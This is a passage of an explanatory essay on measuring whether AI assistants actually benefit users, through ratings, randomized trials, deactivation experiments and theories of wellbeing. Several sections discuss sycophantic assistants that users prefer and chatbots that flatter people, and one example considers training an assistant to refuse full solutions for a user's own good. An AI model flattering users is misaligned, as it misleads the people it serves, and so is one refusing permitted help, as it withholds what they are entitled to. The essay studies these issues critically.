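It is harder to say how much of the difference in ratings was a mistake by users. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot for comparison, because readers often took neutral replies as agreement. They instructed the disapproving chatbot to condemn whatever the user had done, and nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts. Some participants had probably behaved well, and they were right to give lower ratings to a chatbot that told them otherwise. This objection is weaker for the imagined disputes, where the disapproving replies matched the forum's verdict and still got lower ratings. The study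 also measured only intentions, so it doesn't show whether anyone went back to the chatbot or made peace with the other person.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic assistant got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third it would have got if people had picked at random. Letting people try all three matters because what they say they want from AI may differ from what they prefer in use, as *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) points out.

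Participants who chose the agreeable assistant were especially likely to say that it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Many of them may have knowingly chosen the assistant they found most pleasant, which would not be a mistake. A company would be mistaken, however, if it treated their choice as a judgment of the advice. Nearly half of the participants preferred one of the other two assistants, so a taste for agreement is common but far from universal.

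### When leading assistants score the same

In surveys, people rate a product as a whole instead of a single answer. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, collected 388 responses in late 2025, mainly through technology forums. On a scale from 1 to 5, Claude averaged 3.80 among 45 users, ChatGPT 3.78 among 139, and DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant, 3.78 among 40. Differences this small could easily arise by chance.

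Users may still like some of the three more than others. With so few respondents, a true gap of about a third of a point between Claude and ChatGPT, in either direction, would fit the data. That is larger than the measured gap between ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which averaged 3.51. A five-point scale also leaves little room at the top, so if most people are fairly satisfied, scores will bunch between 3.5 and 4 even when some users strongly prefer one assistant. And people who disliked an assistant may have stopped using it before the survey.

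Overall satisfaction also depends on what people compare the product with. ChatGPT received an average rating of 4.16 from respondents who had used it as their first AI assistant and 2.82 from those who had tried another one first. The two groups may differ in other ways, since people who started elsewhere may have more specialised needs. Even so, the 1.34-point gap between them is far larger than any gap between the leading products.

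Awan and colleagues suggest that once assistants are good enough, the interface, style and price may matter more to users than further gains in ability. Their results fit that explanation, but they would also fit if the assistants differed in ability in ways that users can't see. The survey did not measure outcomes, so it can't show that the three assistants are equally accurate or equally beneficial to their users.

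The assistants' scores did differ on more specific questions. For technical and analytical tasks, users rated Claude 4.00 and Gemini 3.19, a difference too large to put down to chance. Someone choosing an assistant for programming would learn more from this comparison than from the overall scores, especially since programmers can often test the answers they get.

### What users know best

People who distrust ratings have to explain why anyone else would judge better than the users themselves. Users know what they are trying to do, how much time they want to spend on it and which mistakes they can accept. Someone who asks for a ready-made birthday message may just dislike writing them. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high approval of disempowering conversations could partly reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and that deferring is often reasonable. An outsider who reads the transcript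 can see that the user handed over a decision, but not whether she would have wanted to make it herself.

Users also notice many real faults. When Awan and colleagues asked what frustrated people most, 22.4% of the 170 answers concerned made-up facts or sources, and others mentioned forgotten instructions and bad arithmetic. Among the Google developers, an angry message often meant that the suggested code didn't work, which developers could check by running it. In the few cases with both a vote and a clearly positive or negative message, the vote tended to match the message.

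A thumbs down is often better evidence than a thumbs up, because users have to notice an error to complain about it but can approve of a response without noticing its errors. Only 5 of those 170 answers mentioned sycophancy. This may be because it bothers few people, but it is also the fault users are least likely to recognise when it affects them.

Still, users sometimes complain about correct answers. Nam and colleagues note that a developer can be annoyed by a correct reply she doesn't understand. Ana voted down the correction that taught her most. An engineer who reads the conversation around a thumbs down can often tell whether the answer was faulty or just unwelcome. If the company only counts the votes, or feeds them straight into training, nobody makes that distinction.

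For some questions, no trial would improve on users' ratings. If a company wants to know whether an assistant's tone is patronising, whether its jokes are funny or whether people enjoy talking to it, users' reactions are what it wants to measure. It still has to ask a fair sample of users, and someone may enjoy a conversation at the time but think less of it a month later. Readers are also the best judges of whether an explanation was hard to follow, but an explanation that feels clear can still leave them unable to solve the next problem.

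## How can actual benefit be measured, and how do those measures fail?

Neither logs nor votes contain the counterfactual, which any measure of benefit needs. If Y stands for an outcome, then for one person:

Benefit = Y(with the assistant) − Y(without it)

For Ana's evening of tutoring, this is 75 − 65 = 10. In a real case we see only one of the two numbers, because a student sits the exam once. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" and described two ways around it.

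Sometimes it is safe to assume that nothing else has changed. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the lamp come on can credit the switch, because lamps rarely light up by themselves. People change for many reasons at once, so researchers usually give up on the individual and estimate an average. They can do this because an average of differences equals the difference between two averages:

Average benefit = average of [Y(with) − Y(without)] = average Y(with) − average Y(without)

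Different people can supply the two averages on the right, provided that chance decides who gets the assistant.

### Four designs

In a random-access trial, researchers randomly give some people the assistant and withhold it from others. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, did this with undergraduates studying an unfamiliar topic and writing an essay. They supervised the students in person, which matters because students given access may not use it, and those denied access can easily get an assistant elsewhere. If half of the students given access use it and each gains 6 points, their group's average rises by only 3, which is the effect of offering the assistant. If a third of the comparison group secretly use one too and gain as much, that group's average rises by 2, and the trial shows a difference of only 1. Dropping the students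 who broke the rules would not fix this, since they may differ from the rest in diligence or confidence.

Researchers can also give everyone an assistant and randomise the version. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial of this kind with 981 people, in which the comparison conditions were ordinary text ChatGPT and conversation on any topic. Such a trial can show that one version leaves people lonelier than another, but not whether either is better than having no chatbot. Most A/B tests have the same limitation.

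In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay existing users to stop using an assistant. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with ChatGPT users. This design covers people who already use the assistant in their daily lives, whereas a random-access trial often studies newcomers, who become harder to find as assistants spread. But stopping doesn't necessarily return people to how they were before they started. A programmer who has relied on an assistant for two years may work more slowly without it than if she had never used it. The experiment also leaves out people who won't stop for the money offered, and they may value the assistant most.

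A before-and-after comparison needs no second group, but it is the weakest of the four designs. People often seek help at a low point, and many low points pass anyway. If someone downloads a companion chatbot in the loneliest week of her year, she will probably feel less lonely a month later whether or not it helped. The design works better when the outcome is stable and the effect is immediate. If a bookkeeper has spent about four hours on the weekly invoices all year, and spends only one from the day she gets an assistant, the assistant is very likely the reason.

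Even a trial with random assignment estimates the effect of a whole condition, not of any particular message from the assistant. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) distinguishes these two effects. If tutored students do better, and the top performers all received a counterexample halfway through, the counterexample may have taught them something, or the assistant may have offered it only to students who were already asking good questions. To find out, researchers would have to randomise who receives the counterexample or make further assumptions.

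### Compared with what?

Holland stresses that an effect is "always relative to another cause". Ana scores 75 after the assistant tutors her for an evening. The table adds invented scores for the alternatives she might have used.

| Alternative | Exam score | Benefit of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 65 | +10 |
| A search engine | 71 | +4 |
| An older model | 74 | +1 |
| A human tutor | 83 | −8 |

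The assistant is beneficial compared with no help and harmful compared with a human tutor. Which comparison matters depends on what Ana would have done without the assistant. If she can't afford a tutor, the −8 compares the assistant with an option she didn't have. If she cancelled her tutor because the assistant was cheaper, she lost those 8 points by switching. A company that compares each model only with the previous one might find a small gain every year without learning whether its users would be better off with something else.

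*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, compared an AI tutor with human tutors among 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Pupils who chatted with the AI tutor went on to solve 66.2% of new problems on later topics, while those who chatted with a human tutor solved 60.7%. But expert tutors checked every message the AI drafted and rewrote any they weren't satisfied with, so an unsupervised AI might have done worse.

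*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a three-week trial in which the comparison group played word games every day, to control for the possibility that any daily activity makes people feel better. The researchers found no significant difference in loneliness between the groups. But if word games relieve loneliness a little, the chatbot could be no more effective than the games and still be better than nothing.

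*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers justify their choice of comparison and state each result with its comparison, population, outcome and period. The claim "The assistant raises exam scores" gives the outcome but omits the other three.

### How many people a trial needs

People differ so much that small effects are hard to see. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, gives a rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each of two groups:

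n = 16/d²

Here d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The rule gives a trial 80% power, meaning that if the effect really is that large, four in five such trials will detect it. A trial detects an effect when its result is so far from zero that, if there were no effect, chance would produce a result at least that far from zero less than 5% of the time.

The 16 comes from the standard error, the typical amount by which chance shifts the difference between two group averages. In units of SD, the standard error is √(2/n). A result counts as a detection if it is more than about 2 standard errors from zero. The true effect has to be about 2.84 standard errors to be detected four times in five. Setting d equal to 2.84 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives roughly 16/d².

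| Effect (SD) | People per group | People in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 128 |
| 0.3 | 178 | 356 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 800 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 3,200 |

An effect of 0.1 SD is one point on Ana's exam, which matters little to one student but could matter across millions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance threshold for new claims, 0.5% instead of 5%, which would raise the 1,600 to about 2,700.

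A trial needs fewer people if researchers also measure everyone's loneliness before it starts, because they can then allow for some people being lonelier to begin with. This multiplies the required sample by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the first measurement and the last (Walters, Jacques and colleagues, 2019, *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*). A correlation of 0.5 reduces 1,600 to 1,200, and one of 0.7 reduces it to about 800. In 20 medical trials that asked patients about their own health, the average correlation was 0.50, so 1,200 is the safer guess for a questionnaire.

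Repeating the follow-up survey reduces the required sample further. If all the measurements correlate with one another at 0.5, a first survey and four later ones reduce it to about 600 people per group. More surveys average out people's good and bad weeks but can't remove lasting differences between people, so the study would still need 400 per group however many surveys it ran. In the World Bank's *Collecting more rounds of data to boost power*, the economist David McKenzie notes that repeated follow-ups help most with outcomes that fluctuate, such as business profits, while one survey before and one after are enough for stable outcomes such as test scores. Zhao and colleagues planned their experiment to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, but with five surveys of their 625 participants they detected an effect of 0.10 SD on loneliness.

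Having each person work both with and without the assistant, in random order, requires the fewest people. With the same correlation of 0.5, it takes about 800 in total instead of 3,200. This works for tasks such as drafting letters, where one attempt has little effect on the next, but not for learning, because Ana can't forget what the assistant taught her before she tries the exam without it.

A null result is informative only when the range of effects that fit the data is narrow, so a null result from a small trial is weak evidence. With 100 people per group, a trial has only about an 11% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.1 SD. Even if the measured difference is exactly zero, the data fit anything from a harm of 0.28 SD to a benefit of 0.28 SD. If such a trial does detect the effect, it must overstate it, since only results beyond about 0.28 SD count as detections.

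### What a large trial can still get wrong

A large trial doesn't help if the researchers measure the wrong outcome, such as Ana's mark on a problem set when what matters is her exam. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Those who could use GPT-4 freely while practising mathematics scored 48% higher in practice than students without it, but 17% lower in the exam, which they took unaided. According to *Verified, not generated* (2026), a version with safeguards largely avoided this harm.

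The measurement period can also be too short. Contractor and Reyes tested their students without AI twice, immediately after the assignment and a week later. Students who had been given access to AI scored higher both times, but the gain was smaller after a week. It lasted among those who had used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had let it write for them. Access was random, but if students chose how to use the AI, those who asked for tutoring may have been more motivated from the start. Li and colleagues argue that some harms build up only over months of use, through many replies that each look acceptable. By the time a trial long enough to catch these harms has results, the company may have replaced the model.

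Longer trials also lose more people, and those who leave are rarely typical. Suppose an assistant has no effect, so 100 students with it and 100 without it would both average 65. If the 20 who struggle most with the assistant drop out, and they would have averaged 50, the remaining 80 average 68.75. The assistant then seems to add nearly 4 points, only because the weakest students left. Uneven drop-out is therefore a warning that the results may be skewed, and possibly a sign of harm in itself. In the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 85.9% of those who gave up AI for two weeks completed the final survey, against 74.3% of the comparison group, who gave it up for a day.

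Trials usually follow only the people who take part, though an assistant can affect others too. If 100 people compete for 10 jobs, for example, a trial might give 50 of them an assistant to help with their applications. If 7 of those 50 are hired and only 3 of the others, the trial shows that the assistant more than doubles an applicant's chances, from 6% to 14%. But if all 100 had the assistant, still only 10 would be hired. A trial can also understate the benefit. If a student with the assistant passes on its explanations to a friend in the comparison group, the friend's score rises and the assistant looks less useful than it is. Researchers can reduce this by randomising whole classes instead of individual students, but they then need more students.

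An average can hide harm to some users. If 80% of users gain 3 points and 20% lose 7, the average is a gain of 1. *Verified, not generated* cites a study by Otis and colleagues in which Kenyan entrepreneurs received an AI business mentor. The mentor made no difference on average, but weaker businesses did worse with it and stronger ones did better.

Researchers can look for such patterns by comparing groups defined before the trial, for instance by earlier exam results. Detecting a difference in benefit between two such groups takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size, so 1,600 people in each arm of the trial becomes 6,400. Comparing many groups after the fact is risky, because at the usual 5% threshold, about one in 20 comparisons will look like a finding even when there is no real difference.

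### "How lonely have you felt?" and "Did it help?"

Some outcomes, such as pain and loneliness, are known mainly to the person who has them, so researchers have to ask. Reporting an outcome is different from rating a treatment. One of the trials that Walters and colleagues analysed compared an exercise programme with physiotherapy for shoulder trouble. Patients reported how much their shoulder hurt and limited them, and the researchers worked out the treatment's effect by comparing the groups, so no patient had to judge whether the treatment had worked.

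A simple test of whether a survey question measures wellbeing or satisfaction is whether someone who never used the assistant could answer it. Anyone can say how often they felt lonely this week, but only a user can be asked whether the assistant made her less lonely. To answer, she has to guess how lonely she would have been without it, which nobody can observe, so she will probably fall back on how much she likes the assistant. Her answer is reported satisfaction, even if a paper labels it "wellbeing".

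The trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* used a loneliness scale that would work for anybody and a scale for emotional dependence on chatbots that makes sense only for people who use one. The dependence scale can be used to compare versions of a chatbot, but not to compare users with non-users.

Even a properly worded question about people's lives can end up partly measuring how much they like the assistant. Participants know whether they have it, and those who are fond of it may describe their week a little more cheerfully. This bias is worse if the question appears in the chat window straight after a pleasant conversation. It is also worse if the question asks about change ("Do you feel less lonely than a month ago?"), because people who can't remember may assume the assistant must have helped. Researchers can ask people with and without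 the assistant the same question on the same day, outside the product, and also ask for facts that are harder to bias, such as how many friends they met that week.

In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, students with AI also reported enjoying their learning more. Students without AI could answer the same question, so enjoyment counts as an outcome. Whether it is itself a benefit depends on what is good for a person.

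### What is good for a person?

Exam scores and income are mostly means to something else. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) uses the word "wellbeing" only for what is good for someone in itself. Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families, and each family suggests its own way of measuring it.

| Theory | What is good for a person | Natural measure |
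|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasure, and freedom from pain | Reports of mood through the day |
| Desire theories | Getting what one wants | Choices, or progress towards stated goals |
| Objective lists | Goods such as knowledge and friendship | Tests of knowledge, time with friends |

Suppose Ben, a widower, starts talking to a companion chatbot every night. His mood improves. He had wanted to rejoin his choir but keeps putting it off, and he now sees his friends once a month instead of once a week. If the chatbot caused all of this, he is better off measured by his mood, but worse off measured by whether he does what he wanted to do or by how often he sees his friends. More data would not settle whether he has benefited overall, because that depends on how much weight each measure should get.

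The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing that none of it was real. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. The objection applies to Ben if part of his pleasure rests on a false belief that the chatbot cares about him. Hedonists can reply that we are attached to real achievements and friendships because they usually bring pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* warns against dismissing hedonism because of this one example.

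Economists came to favour desire theories partly because choices are visible, whereas pleasure is hard to measure. On a desire theory, Ben's nightly visits look like evidence of benefit. But Derek Parfit described a drug that gives no pleasure and creates a strong desire for itself every morning. Because the drug is free and always available, an addict could satisfy thousands of these desires and gain nothing. Many desire theorists therefore give priority to what people want for their lives as a whole, or to what they would want if fully informed. Both changes favour asking people about their goals over counting their visits.

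Objective lists easily account for the experience machine and the drug, but someone has to decide what goes on the list. If friendship is on it, Ben's chatbot may be harming him even though he is content and doesn't miss his friends. Critics call this elitist. Some philosophers answer that listed goods benefit a person only if she also enjoys or wants them.

For many uses of an assistant, the choice between theories of benefit makes little difference. Relief from back pain, for example, is pleasant, wanted and helpful for almost any project. The choice matters most for companionship, entertainment and learning, where a pleasant evening can leave the user worse off in other ways.

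### Who chooses the outcome?

A researcher who picks the outcome to measure can seem paternalistic, as if telling users what ought to matter to them. The objection is more serious when a company acts on the results. Measuring Ana's unaided exam score doesn't restrict her, but training the assistant to refuse to give her full solutions because they lower that score takes away something she may have good reasons to want.

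A view about what is good for people doesn't license anyone to impose it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can hold a demanding theory of wellbeing and still oppose all interference in other people's lives. The list of goods can also include autonomy, meaning running one's own life reflectively. Someone could think that Ben would be better off in the choir, tell him so, and leave the chatbot as it is.

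A more practical reply is to let users name the outcome in advance. Ana might say in September that she wants to pass the exam without help. If researchers record these goals before assigning students to groups, they can later check whether more students reach their own goals with the assistant than without it. The charge of paternalism is much weaker because Ana sets the standard herself. Unlike a rating, she sets it before the assistant has had a chance to please her. Defenders of consumer sovereignty, the idea that people are the best judges of their own interests, could accept this measure as readily as a thumbs up.

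People's goals can be mistaken or too narrow, however. The encyclopedia's example is an orphan raised in a monastery who chooses to remain a monk because he has no idea what life outside is like. Someone who has never had a good teacher may likewise ask only for a finished problem set. Others change their goals for good reasons. A student who drops statistics because she finds she hates it has missed her goal without being harmed, so researchers might let people in both groups revise their goals on fixed dates. Many people also open an assistant without a goal they could state.

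Users are also unlikely to name harms they don't foresee. Someone in Ben's position probably wouldn't write down "keep seeing my friends" before trying a chatbot. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to list possible harms beforehand, such as lost skills or over-reliance, and to ask both groups the same questions about them. The list brings back some of the researcher's judgment about what matters, but users can see it before they agree to take part, and can object to it.

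## Are people who use assistants more better or worse off?

Among people who already use an assistant, how much they use it is a poor indicator of how well their lives are going. When ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks, they became slightly less lonely, but their mood did not detectably improve. Studies disagree in places, partly because most let people choose how much to use the assistant, which makes it hard to tell whether use changed their lives or the reverse.

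### Time spent with Claude

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) compares what Claude users said about their lives with how they used the product. Anthropic surveyed 2,192 users in March 2026, and 624 of them again in September, about their satisfaction with life, confidence in their own capabilities, self-knowledge and relationships. Anthropic also had a version of Claude interview them, and looked at their usage records.

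About 70% of respondents said in March that their lives were going well or very well, according to News' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026). That is close to the figure for the general public, though other surveys word the question differently. The time people spent with Claude, the number of conversations they had and how long they had been users were almost unrelated to any of the four measures. HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* reports that Anthropic found no sign of lower wellbeing even in the heaviest 1% of users. In a sample of this size, 1% is about 22 people, too few to reveal anything but a large difference.

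Diario TI's *Anthropic* lists the study's limits. Participants were paid volunteers, with heavy users and paying customers over-represented. Anthropic wrote the questions itself instead of using established scales. It surveyed only Claude users, so the study compares committed users with somewhat less committed ones and can't show how either group would have fared without an assistant.

Only 28% answered the second survey, and people who had cut down on Claude were more likely to drop out. Some may have cut down because they disliked its effect on them, and others because they had solved the problem that brought them to it. The second survey under-represents both groups.

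### Deliberate use

How people used AI was more closely related to their wellbeing. Anthropic asked whether they used it for a purpose and felt in control of their use, or used it out of habit. Most (86%) called their use a deliberate choice, though 38% said they sometimes opened an assistant out of habit. People who scored higher on intention also scored higher on all four measures of wellbeing.

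Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026) reports that intention was most closely linked to self-knowledge, with a correlation of 0.36. Intention therefore accounts for about 13% of the variation in self-knowledge, and for less in the other measures. Time spent accounts for much less than intention does, but the questions about intention overlap with the questions behind these measures. Someone who believes she knows herself well and runs her own life will probably also say she uses AI deliberately, whatever she actually does with it.

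Infobae's *Uno de cada cuatro jóvenes dice que hace algo peor* (2026) reports that average intention scores rose with age, from 3.54 out of 5 among people aged 18 to 24 to 4.50 among those aged 65 or over. Younger users also scored lower on every measure of wellbeing, so age alone would produce some correlation between intention and wellbeing.

People who felt resigned to AI reported lower wellbeing. One of them missed writing code but thought there was no going back. He may be unhappy because his profession has changed, in which case using AI more deliberately wouldn't help much.

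Anthropic is testing a feature that lets users tell Claude how they want to interact with it and has Claude remember their answer. If Anthropic offered this to a random half of users and then compared their wellbeing with everyone else's, it could find out whether encouraging deliberate use makes people better off, which it can't learn from the survey.

### Younger users feel less capable

Among the 624 people who answered twice, confidence in their own capabilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. The other three measures did not change significantly. Confidence fell by 0.27 among those aged 18 to 24, three times the average. The fall was smaller in each older group, and in the groups aged 35 and over it was small enough to be due to chance.

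Agreement fell most for the statement about gaining new skills and knowledge. Anthropic interprets this as a feeling of slower progress, not a loss of ability. Changes in Claude use did not explain the fall. People who used Claude more in September than in March felt, if anything, slightly more capable, though that result was no longer statistically significant after Anthropic's strictest correction. September is also when many young people start a course or a job and are beginners again. Without a group of non-users of the same age, nobody can tell whether AI contributed to the fall. Anthropic is preparing a study of young people that will include some who don't use Claude.

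The interviews suggest that feeling capable is a poor guide to what someone can do alone. Of 535 people who talked about their skills, 80% named at least one that they had improved or learned, and 15% named one that had got worse. The latter figure was 25% among those aged 18 to 24 and 7% among those aged 45 or over. But Huxiu reports that 69% of the new skills people described involved relying on AI. According to HuffPost Greece, people who had lost a skill did not rate their capabilities any lower. The researchers suspect that many now count what they can do with AI's help as part of their own ability.

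### Lonely people may use assistants more

Anthropic warns that wellbeing may affect how people use AI instead of the other way round. This is reverse causation, where the supposed effect is really the cause. Suppose 100 people who score 60 out of 100 on a loneliness scale talk to an assistant for an hour a day, because they have few other people to talk to. Another 100 people score 40 and use it for ten minutes a day, too little to affect them. A researcher who surveys everyone some months later would get one of these results, depending on what the hour a day really does:

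| True effect of an hour a day | Heavy users | Light users | Heavy users appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points lonelier | 65 | 40 | 25 points lonelier |
| None | 60 | 40 | 20 points lonelier |
| 5 points less lonely | 55 | 40 | 15 points lonelier |
| 20 points less lonely | 40 | 40 | No different |

Heavy use looks harmful in the third row, although the assistant helps. In the last row, the assistant helps a great deal, but the survey shows no correlation. So the near-zero correlations in Anthropic's survey don't show that Claude has no effect on people, because an effect may be cancelling out a difference that already existed between heavier and lighter users.

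The bias can also make the product look better than it is. Among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, those who spent more time with it were more satisfied and more confident. People with absorbing, well-paid jobs may already be satisfied and also have more code to write. If so, the correlation could hide some harm done by the tool.

Surveying the same people repeatedly helps a little, because researchers can check which came first. 404 Media, a technology news site, describes research that surveyed more than 2,000 people once a quarter for a year and linked higher chatbot use to greater loneliness. If people who are unusually lonely in January use chatbots more in April, the April use can't have caused the January loneliness. But a divorce in December might have caused both, so the order of events doesn't prove that loneliness led to the chatbot use.

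### Four weeks with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied this question in 2025 through a four-week trial of 981 people and an analysis of ChatGPT users. The researchers randomly assigned trial participants to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more engaging one, and to have conversations that were personal, non-personal or on any topic they liked. They asked participants to spend about five minutes a day on these conversations, but participants could continue for longer, and some spent much more time than others.

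The latest version of the trial's report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. With about 327 people in each of the three text and voice groups, Lehr's rule implies that the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups. The trial therefore rules out large differences between voice and text, but it could easily have missed a difference of 0.1 standard deviations.

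People who used the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, regardless of condition. But they chose how much to use it, so reverse causation is as possible here as in a survey.

An earlier account, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), found less loneliness, dependence and problematic use among people who spoke to the chatbot than among those who typed, after adjusting for how long they used it. The adjustment is a problem because people chose how long to use the chatbot after the researchers had assigned them to voice or text. Suppose voice has no effect on loneliness but is so easy to use that most people talk for half an hour, whereas only the loneliest type for that long. Half-hour speakers would then be less lonely than half-hour typists. This possible bias is a good reason to prefer the later result.

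Participants as a whole were slightly less lonely after the four weeks than before, and they socialised less. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so these changes could have come from the season, from taking part in a study or from ChatGPT.

In the other half of the project, researchers used automated tools to look for emotional cues in over 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. Very heavy users reported more signs of dependence. Part of this difference is to be expected, because someone who opens ChatGPT twice a month is unlikely to report depending on it. The difference is weak evidence about whether heavy users' lives are going worse.

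Trials that assign some people to no chatbot have found little effect either way. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, a three-week trial with word games, found no difference in loneliness between its two groups. This wasn't because people skipped the chatbot, since both groups did their daily ten minutes on about 6.6 days a week. The chatbot group did report a stronger wish to connect with others after one week and after two. 404 Media describes an experiment with new college students in which texting a random person had a significant effect on loneliness and using a chatbot did not.

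### Use can lead to more use

Even if loneliness drives people to use assistants, that use may also have its own effects. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or another person. They then texted for five minutes with one or the other, assigned at random. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

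People rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had chosen to talk to the AI. But talking to it made people more willing to choose it next time, including those who had wanted a human. Shi and colleagues also looked at the 981 people in the four-week trial. Over the month, participants' preferences for discussing personal matters shifted from people towards AI, but only when their conversations with the AI had turned personal.

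The experiments make it plausible that loneliness leads people to use AI and that using AI can also make them lonelier. A lonely person might try an assistant, like it more than she expected, and turn to it the next time instead of phoning her sister. But preferring AI isn't the same as being lonely, and someone who prefers it may keep all her friends. The experiments also show why studies of voluntary users can make AI look too good, since those users are the most likely to rate it highly.

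### Coming back to Ash

Evidence that more use is associated with better lives comes from a study of Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* follows 1,284 people who started using Ash between January and June 2026. The study had no control group. Two of the four researchers worked for Slingshot, a third received a stipend from it for the study, and the fourth disclosed pay or funding from several organisations, including Slingshot.

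Users answered one question on each subject when they joined and again four weeks later:

| Measure | Scale | At the start | Week 4 | Change (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 0–10 | 4.96 | 5.46 | +0.20 |
| Satisfaction with relationships | 1–9 | 4.50 | 5.03 | +0.25 |
| Sleep quality | 0–10 | 4.38 | 5.02 | +0.26 |
| Days out of the house that week | 0–7 | 4.83 | 5.10 | +0.14 |

Researchers also found no change in how inclined users were to think they had special abilities, a worry with chatbots that flatter people. The improvements are hard to credit to Ash because the study is a before-and-after comparison of people who joined at a low point, with life satisfaction well below the international average of 6.7. It also includes only users who were still answering questions in the app in week 4, when most of those who found Ash useless had already left.

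People who used Ash on more days, in more sessions or for more minutes improved slightly more. Ten extra days of use over the four weeks was associated with about 0.27 more points of life satisfaction, after adjusting for where people started. Each measure of use explained only about 1% of the remaining variation in how people were doing.

The number of messages did not significantly predict any of the four outcomes. The researchers conclude that returning regularly matters more than having long conversations, and suggest encouraging users to come back. Their data support this only weakly. More messages were also associated with better outcomes, though this could be due to chance, and for life satisfaction the range of plausible effects for messages overlaps considerably with the range for minutes.

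Users who sent more messages agreed more strongly that they and Ash were working towards shared goals. Their agreement is closer to reported satisfaction than to an outcome. A company that judged Ash by it would think that longer conversations were helping people, though the evidence barely connects those conversations with sleep, relationships or anything else in users' lives.

Reverse causation could also explain why people who return regularly do better. Someone whose month is going well may find it easier to keep up routines such as a nightly check-in, while someone who is becoming depressed may stop opening the app. The company could test its own advice by sending reminders to a random half of new users. If that half returned more often and their sleep improved more than the other half's, that would be much better evidence that returning helps.

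### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 306 ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for 14 days and another 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. The study tests AI as an everyday assistant rather than a companion, since about 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly to get things done and only about 3% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection.

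Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more among people who gave up AI for two weeks than among those who gave it up for one day. A change of that size would leave an average person less lonely than about 54% of people instead of 50%, and the data are consistent with a true effect of about 0.01 to 0.19 SD. The two-week group also saw others in person more often, by 0.18 SD, and felt more supported. The gap in time spent socialising widened over the two weeks, but the average gap over the whole period could have been due to chance.

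Their written answers suggest how this happened. Some asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Others said they had more free time or paid more attention in conversation. About 42% of the answers mentioned a better social life, another 42% mentioned little or no change, and 9% mentioned a worse or mixed result.

Abstaining had no significant effect on people's emotional state or on broader measures of wellbeing. Zhao and colleagues see the same pattern in earlier trials, including those of relationship-seeking AI. Whether the two-week group ended up better off therefore depends partly on how wellbeing is defined. Their mood did not detectably improve, but they gained a little if friendship and time with others are good in themselves.

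Two weeks after the experiment, when everyone was free to use AI again, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 SD among the 442 people who answered. The estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect had grown. If the assistant had been making people lonelier, it is a little surprising that the effect lasted. People in the two-week group may have kept up the habit of asking other people, or kept using AI less.

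On that second possibility, the two-week group reported using AI much less than the one-day group at the follow-up, but the ChatGPT records shared by 326 people showed no significant difference between the groups. The records are noisy and leave out other assistants, so the reports may still be true. But people who know they gave up AI may expect to have changed and answer accordingly, and the finding on loneliness also relies on self-reports. Having the comparison group give up AI for a day was meant to reduce this problem, but a day is a much smaller sacrifice than two weeks.

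### Who will stop for $40 a week?

Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who would stop using AI for $40 a week, used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and had had an account for at least a month. Of the 7,900 ChatGPT users they screened, 2,895 were willing to stop, and 1,250 met all the conditions.

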